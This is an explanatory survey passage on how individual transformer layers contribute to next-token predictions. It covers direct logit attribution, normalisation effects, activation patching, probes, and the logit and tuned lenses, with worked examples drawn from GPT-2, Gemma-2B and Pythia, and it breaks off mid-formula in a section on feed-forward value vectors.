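# How individual transformer layers contribute to next-token predictions

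## How layers build a prediction, and how a contribution is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The network is a stack of layers with the same design. Each layer adds something to an internal state, and the last step turns the final state into probabilities. Because the state is a running total, one can examine how any single addition affected the prediction.

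A layer can change a prediction according to what tokens mean, or it can act on individual tokens. After "The film was", a layer might raise *good*, *great* and *wonderful* and lower *bad*, *awful* and *boring*. This is a category-level shift, in which tokens that share a meaning go up or down together. Or the layer might raise *great* and leave *wonderful* unchanged. This is a token-level shift, which singles out one token even from its near-synonyms. Both shifts make a positive continuation more likely, and some common measurements give nearly the same result for both, so the choice of measurement matters.

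Most of the evidence comes from small models, which here means models with about 10 million to a few billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). There is no agreed threshold. Many studies use the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 layers, while its successor GPT-3 has 96. Researchers use small models mostly for practical reasons. Nguyễn (2024), in *Logit Prisms*, chose Google's Gemma-2B because it runs on an ordinary PC without a graphics processor.

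### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Common words are usually single tokens, while others are split into pieces. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B splits *Hanoi* into *H* and *anoi* (Nguyen, 2026, *IG-Lens*). The embedding matrix then gives each token a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the layers update at that token's position.

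*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream can be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes a vector and adds it back to the stream, which does no computation itself. The added vector stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

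Every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, forms a weighted sum of vectors from those positions, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. The layer adds the heads' outputs together. The feed-forward part (many papers call it the MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, typically four times the width of the stream. It then applies a non-linear function to each neuron and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's width.

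*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) writes out the arithmetic of one layer for the design that most current language models share. With x for the stream as it enters the layer:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

Norm rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before each part uses it, without rescaling the stream itself. The layer update is x″ − x, the sum of what the two parts added.

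After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

probability of w = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

Because of the division, only differences between logits affect the output. For example, adding 1 to every logit leaves the output unchanged (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

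A model with no layers can still predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues begin with this case, in which the model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. Because the model uses only the current token, it can at best reproduce bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows the current one. Every deeper model contains the same direct path, which often seems to cover pairs like *Barack* and *Obama* that no general grammatical rule would produce. The layers therefore add their updates to an existing prediction, and some of what they add corrects it.

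### The prediction as a sum

Write e for the embedding, and aᵢ and mᵢ for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of layer i. The final state of a model with n layers is then

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Leave the final normalisation aside for a moment. The logit of a token w is the dot product of x with the unembedding vector of w, and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, use exactly this step to split a logit into one term for the embedding and one for each part of each layer. Multiplying an update by the unembedding in this way is direct logit attribution. It yields a number for every token in the vocabulary, so each layer comes out with a long list of pushes up and down, and the question about categories and tokens is a question about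 the pattern in that list. (The logit lens, which *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) treats as the parent of the method, applies the unembedding to the whole stream part-way up instead of to one update.)

The final normalisation complicates this. Nguyễn gives the full expression for a model like Gemma-2B, with U for the unembedding matrix, g for a fixed list of scaling factors that the model learned in training, and s for the root mean square of the summed vector:

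logits = U · diag(g) · (e + a₁ + m₁ + … + aₙ + mₙ) / s

Everything here is linear except s. The model computes s from the total, so s depends on all the updates at once and belongs to none of them. The way out is to run the model, record the value that s took, and treat it as a constant. Then P = U · diag(g) / s is one fixed matrix, and

logits = P·e + P·a₁ + P·m₁ + … + P·aₙ + P·mₙ

holds exactly, because s is the number by which the model really divided in that run. If one normalised each update separately, by its own size, the pieces would no longer add up to the logits. GPT-2 uses a slightly different normalisation, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector and adds a fixed list of numbers at the end. Neither of these does any harm. Subtracting a mean is linear, and the fixed list adds a constant to each logit that no layer has to answer for.

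Even when the contributions sum exactly to the logit, they may not show the full effect of each update, because an update can also change s. In an invented example, the stream has two numbers, and dividing them by s gives the logits of tokens A and B, respectively. One update adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 4), so the total is (3, 4), s is 3.54, and A's logit is 0.85. Attribution gives the update (0, 4) a contribution of zero to A. But deleting that update shrinks the total to (3, 0), which lowers s to 2.12 and raises A's logit to 1.41. The update had therefore lowered A's logit by 0.57, solely by making the vector longer.

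Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how large this discrepancy is in practice. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and recomputed the normalisation. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). They also fine-tuned a copy of the model in which a constant replaced the divisor s. The discrepancy was 0% in that copy, as the algebra requires, and 58% in a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

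An average error of half the effect is large for a method that people often treat as exact accounting. But that figure is for raw logits, and the algebra suggests that the method is more accurate for comparisons between tokens. For a single token, the error equals the score that the rest of the sum gives the token, before division, times the change in 1/s. For the difference between two tokens, the error equals the difference between their scores times the same change, and that difference may well be much smaller than either score when both tokens are plausible candidates.

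Some neurons act almost wholly through s. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward part of GPT-2 Medium, whose large output weights move all logits by about the same amount. Attribution would show almost no effect from these neurons, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet when they replaced each neuron's activation with its average value, the original model's predictions got worse. The same replacement made no difference in the copy without normalisation.

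Attribution also leaves out any effect an update has by changing the input of later layers. The sources disagree on this point. Nguyen recommends attribution by component for measuring a layer's total causal effect, but Baroni and colleagues define the quantity it approximates as the direct effect, the part that no later component mediates. Baroni and colleagues must be right, because the projection multiplies an update by the unembedding without running the later layers.

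Nguyen's other complaint is better founded. People usually care about probabilities, but layer contributions that add up in logits don't add up in probabilities, because of the softmax. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Nguyen instead computes the probability of a chosen token from the stream after each layer and credits each layer with the change. These changes add up to the total by construction. For *anoi* in "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the last of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers gets 0.59 of a total change of 1.00. However, a layer's credit depends on everything that came before it and on which layers one includes, since a layer inherits the credit of any skipped just below it. Logits remain more convenient for comparing one layer's effect on many tokens.

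### Capital cities in Gemma-2B

Nguyễn gave Gemma-2B the prompt "The capital city of France is" and computed how much the embedding and each attention and feed-forward part contributed to the logits of nine capitals: Paris, Moscow, Hanoi, Dublin, Amsterdam, Tehran, Seoul, London and Tokyo. The model correctly ranks Paris first. The largest contributions to the *Paris* logit are at the two ends of the network, so someone who looked only at their size would conclude that the prediction happens there. The embedding makes a strong positive contribution, and the attention part of layer 1 makes an equally strong negative one.

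Nguyễn suspects that this is an artefact of the model's design. Gemma-2B uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so an input token strongly predicts itself, and the model has to undo that prediction straight away. Whatever the cause, the two contributions cancel each other, and neither is closely related to France.

Most contributions are similar for all nine cities, but the attention part of layer 15 favours Paris over the other eight. Nguyễn split that contribution further and found that it comes largely from head 6 acting on the token *France*. When the embeddings of other countries were passed through the same chain of matrices, the output favoured each country's own capital.

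Ferrando and colleagues measure contributions to the difference between two logits, such as those for *has* and *have*, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. In their example, GPT-2 Small's choice of verb depends mainly on the head noun of the subject, which is the noun the verb should agree with in English.

But Nguyễn's nine candidates are all capitals, so contrasts among them can't show whether a layer favours cities over other tokens. A contribution that raises all nine could be a shift towards cities in general, or it could be a constant added to every token's logit, which changes no probability. Testing whether a layer favours a category requires comparing tokens within the category and also comparing them with tokens outside it.

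### Telling a category from a single token

In an invented example, the vocabulary has four words, *happy*, *glad*, *sad* and *gloomy*, which start with equal logits and therefore a probability of 0.25 each. One layer update changes their logits by (+1, +1, −1, −1), in that order. A different update changes them by (+2, 0, 0, 0).

| | After (+1, +1, −1, −1) | After (+2, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of *happy* | 0.44 | 0.71 |
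| Probability of *glad* | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Probability of *sad* | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Probability of *gloomy* | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Total for the positive words | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Change in logit of *happy* minus logit of *glad* | 0 | 2 |
| Share of the sum of squares between categories | all | one third |

The category-level shift (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the token-level shift (+2, 0, 0, 0) both raise the total probability of positive words from 0.50, to 0.88 and 0.81 respectively. These totals alone don't show which kind of shift occurred. The token-level shift raises the total even though *glad* loses more than half its probability.

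*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) uses totals of this sort. It sums the probabilities of a set of words that fit an idiom's figurative reading, does the same for the literal reading, and records how each sum changes after an intervention. This is a reasonable way to find out which reading gains, but it cannot show whether the gain is spread over the set or concentrated on one word.

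The difference between the logits of *happy* and *glad* distinguishes the two updates in this example, since it stays at 0 after one and rises to 2 after the other. But it covers only that pair, so an update of (0, 0, +2, 0), which raises only the logit of *sad*, also leaves the difference at 0.

We can cover all four words at once by measuring the share of the update's variation that lies between the categories. We first subtract the update's mean from each entry, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. The update (+1, +1, −1, −1) already has mean 0, and its squares sum to 4. Each entry equals its category's average, so all of the variation lies between categories. The update (+2, 0, 0, 0) has mean 0.5 and becomes (+1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), whose squares sum to 3. The positive words now average +0.5 and the negative words −0.5. Replacing each entry with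 its category's average gives squares that sum to 1, so one third of the variation lies between categories. The other two thirds comes from the gap between *happy* and *glad*.

An update that raises only a single word has a share of one third here, and so does an update in a random direction, on average. A share of one third is therefore not evidence of even a partial preference for the category. For categories of equal size, this baseline is the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of words minus one. With 50 positive and 50 negative words, it would be 1/99, or about 1%. A reported share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many words were used to calculate it.

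An update can also do both. (+2, +1, −1, −2) has a share of 90%, and it still favours *happy* over *glad* by one logit. Nguyễn's second experiment shows something similar at the level of neurons. Given "7+2=", Gemma-2B correctly predicts 9, and the feed-forward part of layer 16 favours 9 over the other digits by a wide margin. That part has 16,384 neurons, most of them inactive on this prompt. One of the most active neurons separates odd digits from even digits, which is a category-level contribution. Another raises 7 in particular, and a third lowers it. No single neuron strongly favours 9, but their contributions add up to a peak there, so a strong preference for one token comes from contributions that partly act on groups.

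### Ablation, patching and probes

Attribution doesn't require changing the model's computation. But the most direct way to find out what a component does in the full computation is to change the component and see how that affects the prediction.

Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda think mean ablation is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations. Unlike attribution, ablation includes effects that pass through later layers, because those layers run again on the altered stream. It therefore measures how much the output depends on the component when the rest of the model can adjust to the change. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then perform part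 of its function. They cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that such backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. A component can thus look less important under ablation than it normally is. It can also look more important, or important for the wrong reason, if the altered stream is unlike anything that occurred in training.

Ablation also reveals little about what information a layer contributes. If deleting a layer lowers the probability of *wonderful* after a glowing review, the layer may have carried the sentiment, the grammar that calls for an adjective, or the fact that the text is in English.

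Activation patching narrows this down by copying an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with *Paris* and *Rome*. The experimenter runs both prompts, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards *Paris*, that activation carried enough information about the difference between the prompts to change the prediction. The prompts share the same language, grammar and kind of question, so these can't explain the result, and the experiment can't show which parts of the model handle them. To study sentiment, an experimenter would pair a positive review with a negative one and keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible.

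A component can matter even if patching it leaves the output unchanged, although *PatchLens* says the relevant information was then elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with *Prize*. A head copies *Nobel* to the position of *Peace*, and a neuron responds to the two together. Copying only that head's output into a run on random words changes nothing, because *Peace* is still missing. Patching in the opposite direction, from the random words into the run on "Nobel Peace", does break the prediction. The first patch shows that the head is not sufficient, and the second shows that it is necessary. Patching in the second direction can also miss a component if a backup head takes over its role.

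The choice of output measure also affects the results of interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits because, as in the four-word example, it leaves out components that raise both candidates equally. They warn that the difference can also shift because a patch has damaged the model and lowered the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to check the two tokens separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that changing the output measure or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

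A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the model's internal activations, without changing the model. Belinkov (2021) critically reviews the method's record in *Probing Classifiers*. If a probe accurately predicts sentiment from the stream after layer 5, the stream at that point contains information about sentiment. Layer 5 may not have added that information, since the stream keeps what earlier layers added, and later layers may never use it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

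The probe may also not have found the property itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how a probe can score well by memorising word identities, and how researchers check for this with control tasks, in which each word type gets a random label. A probe that has only learned that *wonderful* goes with the label "positive" has detected a token rather than sentiment.

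Experiments have tested how far probe results differ from intervention results. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that ordinary least-squares probes in a toy transformer decoded their target along directions that failed intervention tests. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed, provided that the experimenters had used intervention tests to set the strength of the penalty. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B, a larger model than most discussed here, using a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits an activation into many separate features) to see what the probe relied on. Only about 12% of the features that ranked highest for the probe also ranked highest for their influence on the model's behaviour. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that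 mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects in an image. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, although a probe could barely recover the count from them. In the final layers, a probe easily recovered the count from the vectors at the same positions, but changing those vectors had no effect on the answer.

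## Reading GPT-2's prediction after every layer

The logit lens, the parent of direct logit attribution, turns the whole residual stream at some point part-way through the model into a complete next-token prediction. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong. With xₗ for the stream after layer l and U for the unembedding matrix,

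lens logits after layer l = U · Norm(xₗ)

where Norm is the model's own final normalisation. (The 2020 version left out the learned scaling that follows the normalisation, but later versions include it.)

The model's real logits are U · Norm(xₗ + all later updates). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the logit lens as setting the later updates to zero, so a reading is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

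### The 2020 experiment

The main example in the post uses the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, a stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input text is part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract, and the plots show the top-ranked token at each position after every second layer.

The earliest readings were sometimes nonsense, such as *Garland*. Others had the right part of speech or register but little connection to the sentence. Somewhere in the middle of the network, the readings became good guesses, which the later layers refined. Some positions skipped one of these phases.

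After "an aut", the top prediction was at first *oreceptor* and later the correct *oregressive*. Both complete a technical word that begins with *aut*, so they are similar mainly in form. After "model with 175", the top prediction was *million* and then a comma; the correct *billion* did not become the top prediction. After "GPT-3, an", the early top predictions included *enormous* and *massive*. This looks like a general preference for words about size, but we can't tell from two top tokens whether the layers had also raised the probability of *huge* and *vast*.

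The top token shows only part of a layer's prediction, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank that each layer gave to the final layer's top token. By the middle layers, this token was usually already among the leading candidates, even where their order still differed from the final one.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the reading is almost exactly the current token. The most surprising result was that this token stopped dominating the reading after a single layer, instead of fading gradually through the middle layers. The post measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. By that measure, the reading after the first layer was already closer to the final prediction than to the input.

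Two readers' comments led nostalgebraist to qualify this result. KL divergence is not a true distance, because its value depends on which distribution comes first. Comparing every layer with the input instead of the final output still showed a fast jump after the first layer, but a much smaller one. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000 tokens. So the first layer removed the input token from the top of the list without erasing it. This fits the early cancellation that Nguyễn found in Gemma-2B.

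How highly the input token ranked across the layers depended on the context, and it varied widely even among three commas in the same passage. In another test, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated its first three words. GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma*, but the word reached the top of the readings only in the very last layers. At the position where *plasma* had first occurred, its rank stayed very high through the network. GPT-2 had evidently carried information about this fairly rare token through most of its layers, even though the top readings at the final position showed almost no sign of it.

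The architecture doesn't guarantee that a logit lens will work. Each layer could rotate the stream into new coordinates, and the next layer could compensate for the rotation. The final predictions would stay the same, but the intermediate readings would be meaningless. The post gives two reasons why this mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Layers add to the stream, so keeping the existing coordinates is easy, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over one large change.

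### The tuned lens

In May 2021, nostalgebraist extended the experiment to the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts within each layer, and to other models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The lens extracted little of use from the research group EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, a failure that later researchers took up. nostalgebraist also tried a variant that passes xₗ through the model's last layer before the unembedding. According to Belrose and colleagues, this helped only partly, and the readings from GPT-Neo-2.7B still made no sense before layer 21.

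Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, unlike in GPT-2, the top reading was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They also found that the lens was biased toward certain tokens. Averaged over a large sample of text, its readings gave these tokens more probability than the model's final output did. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, it was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, which differ in size by a factor of 75. This bias makes it hard to treat the readings as a belief that gradually responds to evidence, because anyone who knows the bias can predict the direction of the next change.

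They give two explanations. The first is that the plain lens arbitrarily replaces the later layers' updates with zero. If the average of those updates across texts isn't zero, the model can come to rely on that average, which the plain lens leaves out. The second is that the stream represents information differently from layer to layer. Some layers introduce a few dimensions with very large variance, and even when these are excluded, the correlations among the remaining dimensions change with depth.

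GPT-Neo's input embeddings may also contribute. *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports that their average length is 11.4 and that their mean vector has length 11, so nearly all of each embedding is the same for every token. If this shared part stays in the stream until the last layer removes it, readings from earlier layers would mostly reflect it.

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by adding a trained map, which Belrose and colleagues call a translator, for each layer:

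tuned lens logits after layer l = U · Norm(Aₗ·xₗ + bₗ)

Aₗ is a square matrix that converts the stream's coordinates to those of the final layer. The vector bₗ adds the average of what the later layers would have contributed. Together they form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

The model's weights stay fixed while the translators are trained. Each translator initially leaves its input unchanged, and training adjusts it to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens reading. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, training doesn't reward the translator for learning facts that the model doesn't use.

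The tuned readings had consistently lower perplexity than the untuned ones across model families that included GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and GPT-Neo, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. Lower perplexity means that they gave more probability to the words that actually followed. Their bias was also much lower.

Interventions also gave some support. In Pythia-410M, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream that most affected the tuned reading at layer 18, then removed each one from the model by mean ablation. Directions with larger effects on the tuned reading tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia-160M, they replaced parts of the stream with the same parts from other texts. At every layer, the resulting changes in the model's output agreed somewhat better with changes in the tuned reading than with changes in the plain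 reading. The agreement was weaker in early layers for both readings.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) shows what the extra training can reveal by tracing how a model gets from *best* to *worst* in "it was the best of times". With the plain lens, the relevant parts became readable only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, one feed-forward unit already raised *worst* at layer 3, and a unit at layer 5 read as *opposite*. An attention head at layer 5 gave *ever*, *imaginable* and *possible*, which commonly follow superlatives.

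The paper interprets the unit whose reading is *opposite* as an antonym operation. That would be an abstract contribution, and its reading would be a single token only because the vocabulary happens to have a word for it. But the reading alone can't establish this, because the translator is trained to predict the final output from whatever the stream contains. If some pattern at layer 3 regularly precedes a final prediction of *worst*, the translator can map that pattern to *worst*, even if the layers in between do most of the computation that produces that prediction.

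For the same reason, a tuned reading can look more category-level than the stream is. Suppose the model ends up predicting *great* in one group of contexts and *wonderful* in another, equally common group, but an affine map can't distinguish the groups at layer 5. The reading that minimises the average KL divergence then gives each word a probability of one half. The two near-synonyms may appear together because the layer favours positive words in general, or because it holds information about the particular word in a form that the translator can't extract.

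The improvement doesn't extend to every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses on larger models that take images as well as text, at the positions that hold parts of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points for one pair of language model and image encoder, and lowered it for the other three. Checking a study's formula also helps to identify which lens it used. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), which compares GPT-2 with the smaller DistilGPT-2, calls its method the tuned lens but gives the formula for the plain lens, which has no translator.

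### When a prediction settles

Reading the prediction after every layer shows when the top token stops changing. Different studies call this layer the prediction depth, the saturation layer or the settling layer. Belrose and colleagues compared it, in Pythia-12B, with how early in training the model reached its final answer to the same question. With the tuned lens, questions that took longer to learn also tended to settle at later layers, on all 11 tasks. The plain lens usually gave a weaker correlation and sometimes a negative one. On a task about whether two questions are duplicates, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the plain one. The model and the questions were the same, so the settling layer depends a great deal on the lens.

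That caution applies to several studies that report a difference between function words, such as *of* and *and*, and content words. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the plain lens to a 12-layer GPT-2 processing a sentence about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. After *figure* and *field*, the model predicted the correct next words, *in* and *of* respectively, from an early layer onward.

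*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta et al., 2025) generalises this kind of observation into an account called guess-then-refine. Early layers promote frequent tokens as statistical guesses because they have little information about the context, and later layers replace most of these guesses with tokens that fit the context. Function words and the set of valid answers to a multiple-choice question appear early, while content words, recalled facts and the results of reasoning appear late.

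The account is plausible, but both lenses can also produce frequent tokens because of how they work. The plain lens is biased towards certain tokens. In the tuned lens, when the stream contains little that the translator can use, the best forecast is roughly the model's average output, which is mostly frequent words. The vector bₗ can supply that average even if no layer has promoted those words. The Jacobian lens, which maps a state to the top of the model using the average effect of small changes, can have a similar problem. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the top tokens in one version were all generic filler. So if a lens predicts *the* after an early layer, that is weak evidence that the early layers promoted it.

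In *LayerLens*, Rathi (2026) measured when predictions settle by part of speech, using 2,500 sentences from news, science, stories, social media and computer code. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, and Rathi used the plain lens. Rathi tracked the rank of the actual next word at every position and defined the settling layer as the first at which this rank stayed exactly the same for five consecutive layers. Conjunctions settled at layer 22 on average, determiners and prepositions at 25, nouns, verbs and auxiliaries at 27, and proper nouns at 28. The order was similar across the four types of text other than code.

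These averages result largely from assigning the last layer's number to tokens that never met the criterion. A run of five layers in a 28-layer model can start no later than layer 24, so if the settling layer is the start of the run, an average of 27 means that most nouns and verbs never settled. This is unsurprising, because a word the model hasn't predicted would have to keep exactly the same rank among 151,936 tokens to settle. Verbs failed to rank first at any layer in 81% of cases, compared with 33% for determiners. The table is therefore much more informative about which words the model can predict than about when it predicts them.

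The averages also leave out predictions that settled before layer 10, because Rathi considered the earlier readings unreliable. A settled prediction could still change in later layers. When Rathi stopped the computation for conjunctions around the layer where they settled, the prediction matched the full model's in 85% of cases.

LayerLens gives no corresponding table for GPT-2. Instead, Rathi rescaled the depth of both models to the same range and compared the patterns for 11 parts of speech. Cosine similarity, where 1 means an identical shape, averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.80 for verbs to almost 1 for conjunctions. Rathi takes this as evidence of a general property of transformers. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two models, especially without a baseline for how similar two unrelated patterns would be.

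The most recent figures come from Hu (2026), *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, which applied the plain lens to six larger models, of 7 to 21 billion parameters, as they responded to nine prompts. Hu defined the settling layer as the first layer from which the top reading matches the model's final choice through all later layers. This definition avoids the problem of words that the model never predicts. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, including 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, at 33%.

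Llama-3.1-8B was the only model in the group with no training after pretraining. It also repeated itself heavily, using only 45 distinct tokens in one run of 2,048. Its predictions may have settled earlier because repeated text is easy to predict, in which case the figure would be a poor guide to how the model handles ordinary prose.

Hu also measured the entropy of the readings, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on a few. Entropy first rose with depth, then fell around the middle of the network, so the probability was concentrated on fewer tokens before the top token became final. Entropy can't show whether those tokens share a meaning, because three equally likely tokens have the same entropy whether they are *great*, *good* and *wonderful* or *great*, *the* and *seven*.

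Settling layers have a similar limitation. A change from *great* to *wonderful* delays settling just as much as a change from *great* to *seven*. If two candidates have logits of 5.0 and 4.9, an update that moves one of them by 0.2 can change which ranks first, but the settling layer doesn't reflect an earlier update that raised both by several points. Late settling therefore shows that the top token was still changing in the late layers, but not that those layers contributed more than earlier ones, or that they acted on single tokens while the earlier ones acted on meanings.

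### Word-like readings in GPT-2 and Pythia

One can also look at what kind of tokens the top readings are, regardless of which token ranks first. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) took the ten highest readings at every layer for 2,398 sentence beginnings and counted how many were in a standard list of English words. They did this for the small GPT-2 and for Pythia-160M, which is similar in size.

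In Pythia, very few early readings were words. The share rose quickly and levelled off around the tenth of 13 readings. In GPT-2, the share was fairly high from the start, dropped just before the end and rose sharply at the output. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues think Pythia starts low because it has separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, so its stream begins in coordinates that the unembedding can already decode.

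Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also took 3,085 sentences that people had completed and tracked the probability of those completions through the layers. In GPT-2 it changed abruptly at the last layer, while in Pythia it rose gradually. Yet the two models' final probabilities correlated at 0.92. They conclude that the models reach similar predictions by very different computations. That may be right, but Belrose and colleagues' results suggest that at least part of the difference may arise because the plain lens fits the intermediate layers of one model better than those of the other. Repeating the comparison with a tuned lens would help to distinguish these explanations.

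A high share of words also doesn't mean that the readings relate to the prompt's topic. In one prompt, the ecosystem of Easter Island was suffering from the effects of something. GPT-2's top ten at layer 9 were *the*, *a*, *an*, *this*, *in*, *its*, *their*, *all* and two punctuation marks. Pythia's readings at layer 2 were mostly strings of brackets, but its final list included *climate*, *disease*, *cold* and *starvation* alongside *the* and *a*.

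### Themes outside the top ten

Layer 9 may have held information about damage to ecosystems even though GPT-2's list doesn't show it. A lens outputs only scores for tokens, so a theme appears in a top-ten list only if several of its words rank that high. In an invented example, *the*, *a* and other function words have logits of about 10, while the logits of *pollution*, *erosion* and *drought* all rise from 3 to 7. The whole category shifts strongly, with each of the three words becoming about 55 times as likely relative to the function words, but the top-ten list doesn't change.

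The remedy is to use the full list of logits and compare words inside the theme with equally frequent words outside it. Even this finds only information that the unembedding can turn into token scores. *PatchLens* points out that a model can use information downstream that never appears as a top token. Kongmanee adds that a middle layer may do something other than move towards the next token, such as change how the model weighs the context, and logits don't directly capture this.

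A theme shared by the lens's top tokens is also easy to over-interpret. Like a probe, a lens reads everything added to the residual stream so far, so crediting a particular layer requires knowing what that layer changed.

### Differences between successive readings

The obvious way to isolate a layer is to subtract the reading before it from the reading after it. The result resembles direct logit attribution, but it is a different quantity. Let sₗ be the number by which the normalisation divides the stream after layer l, and let g be the learned scaling factors, as in the formula for Gemma-2B. If the next layer adds the vector d, the difference between the two readings is

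U · diag(g) · d / sₗ₊₁ + (sₗ / sₗ₊₁ − 1) × (reading after layer l)

Direct logit attribution is U · diag(g) · d / s, where s is the divisor at the end of the model. The first term above is the same vector of scores with a different divisor, so its scores have the right relative sizes across tokens but usually the wrong overall scale. The second term rescales the entire previous reading because d has changed the length of the stream, regardless of which tokens d promotes.

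This second term can look like a shift between categories. Suppose that after some layer the readings for *happy*, *glad*, *sad* and *gloomy* are (+2, +2, −2, −2). The next layer adds a vector that contributes nothing to any of the four words but doubles the divisor. The readings become (+1, +1, −1, −1), a change of (−1, −1, +1, +1). Among these four words, the combined probability of the positive ones falls from 0.98 to 0.88. By the measure from the four-word example in the previous section, all of the variation in this change is between the categories. A researcher who looked only at successive readings would conclude that the layer favours negative words as a group, but direct logit attribution correctly assigns the layer a contribution of zero to each word.

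Dividing both streams by the same recorded value of s removes the second term, so the difference is exactly the direct logit attribution. This isn't enough with a tuned lens, because each layer has its own translator. Even a layer that added nothing to the stream would appear to change the prediction if the translators before and after it differed.

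## Concepts in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and WikiLM

Direct logit attribution gives one list of token scores for each layer update. One can split the feed-forward part of the update further because it is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Some of the best-known evidence that layers work with meanings comes from researchers who examined these vectors one at a time. When they examined the whole sum, most of the meaning seemed to be lost.

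### Value vectors

The feed-forward part has two matrices. The first holds one vector per neuron, called its key. The dot product of the key with the incoming stream, after the non-linear function f, is the neuron's activation. The second matrix holds another vector per neuron, its value vector, which is as wide as the stream. With x for the input, kᵢ for the keys and vᵢ for the value vectors,

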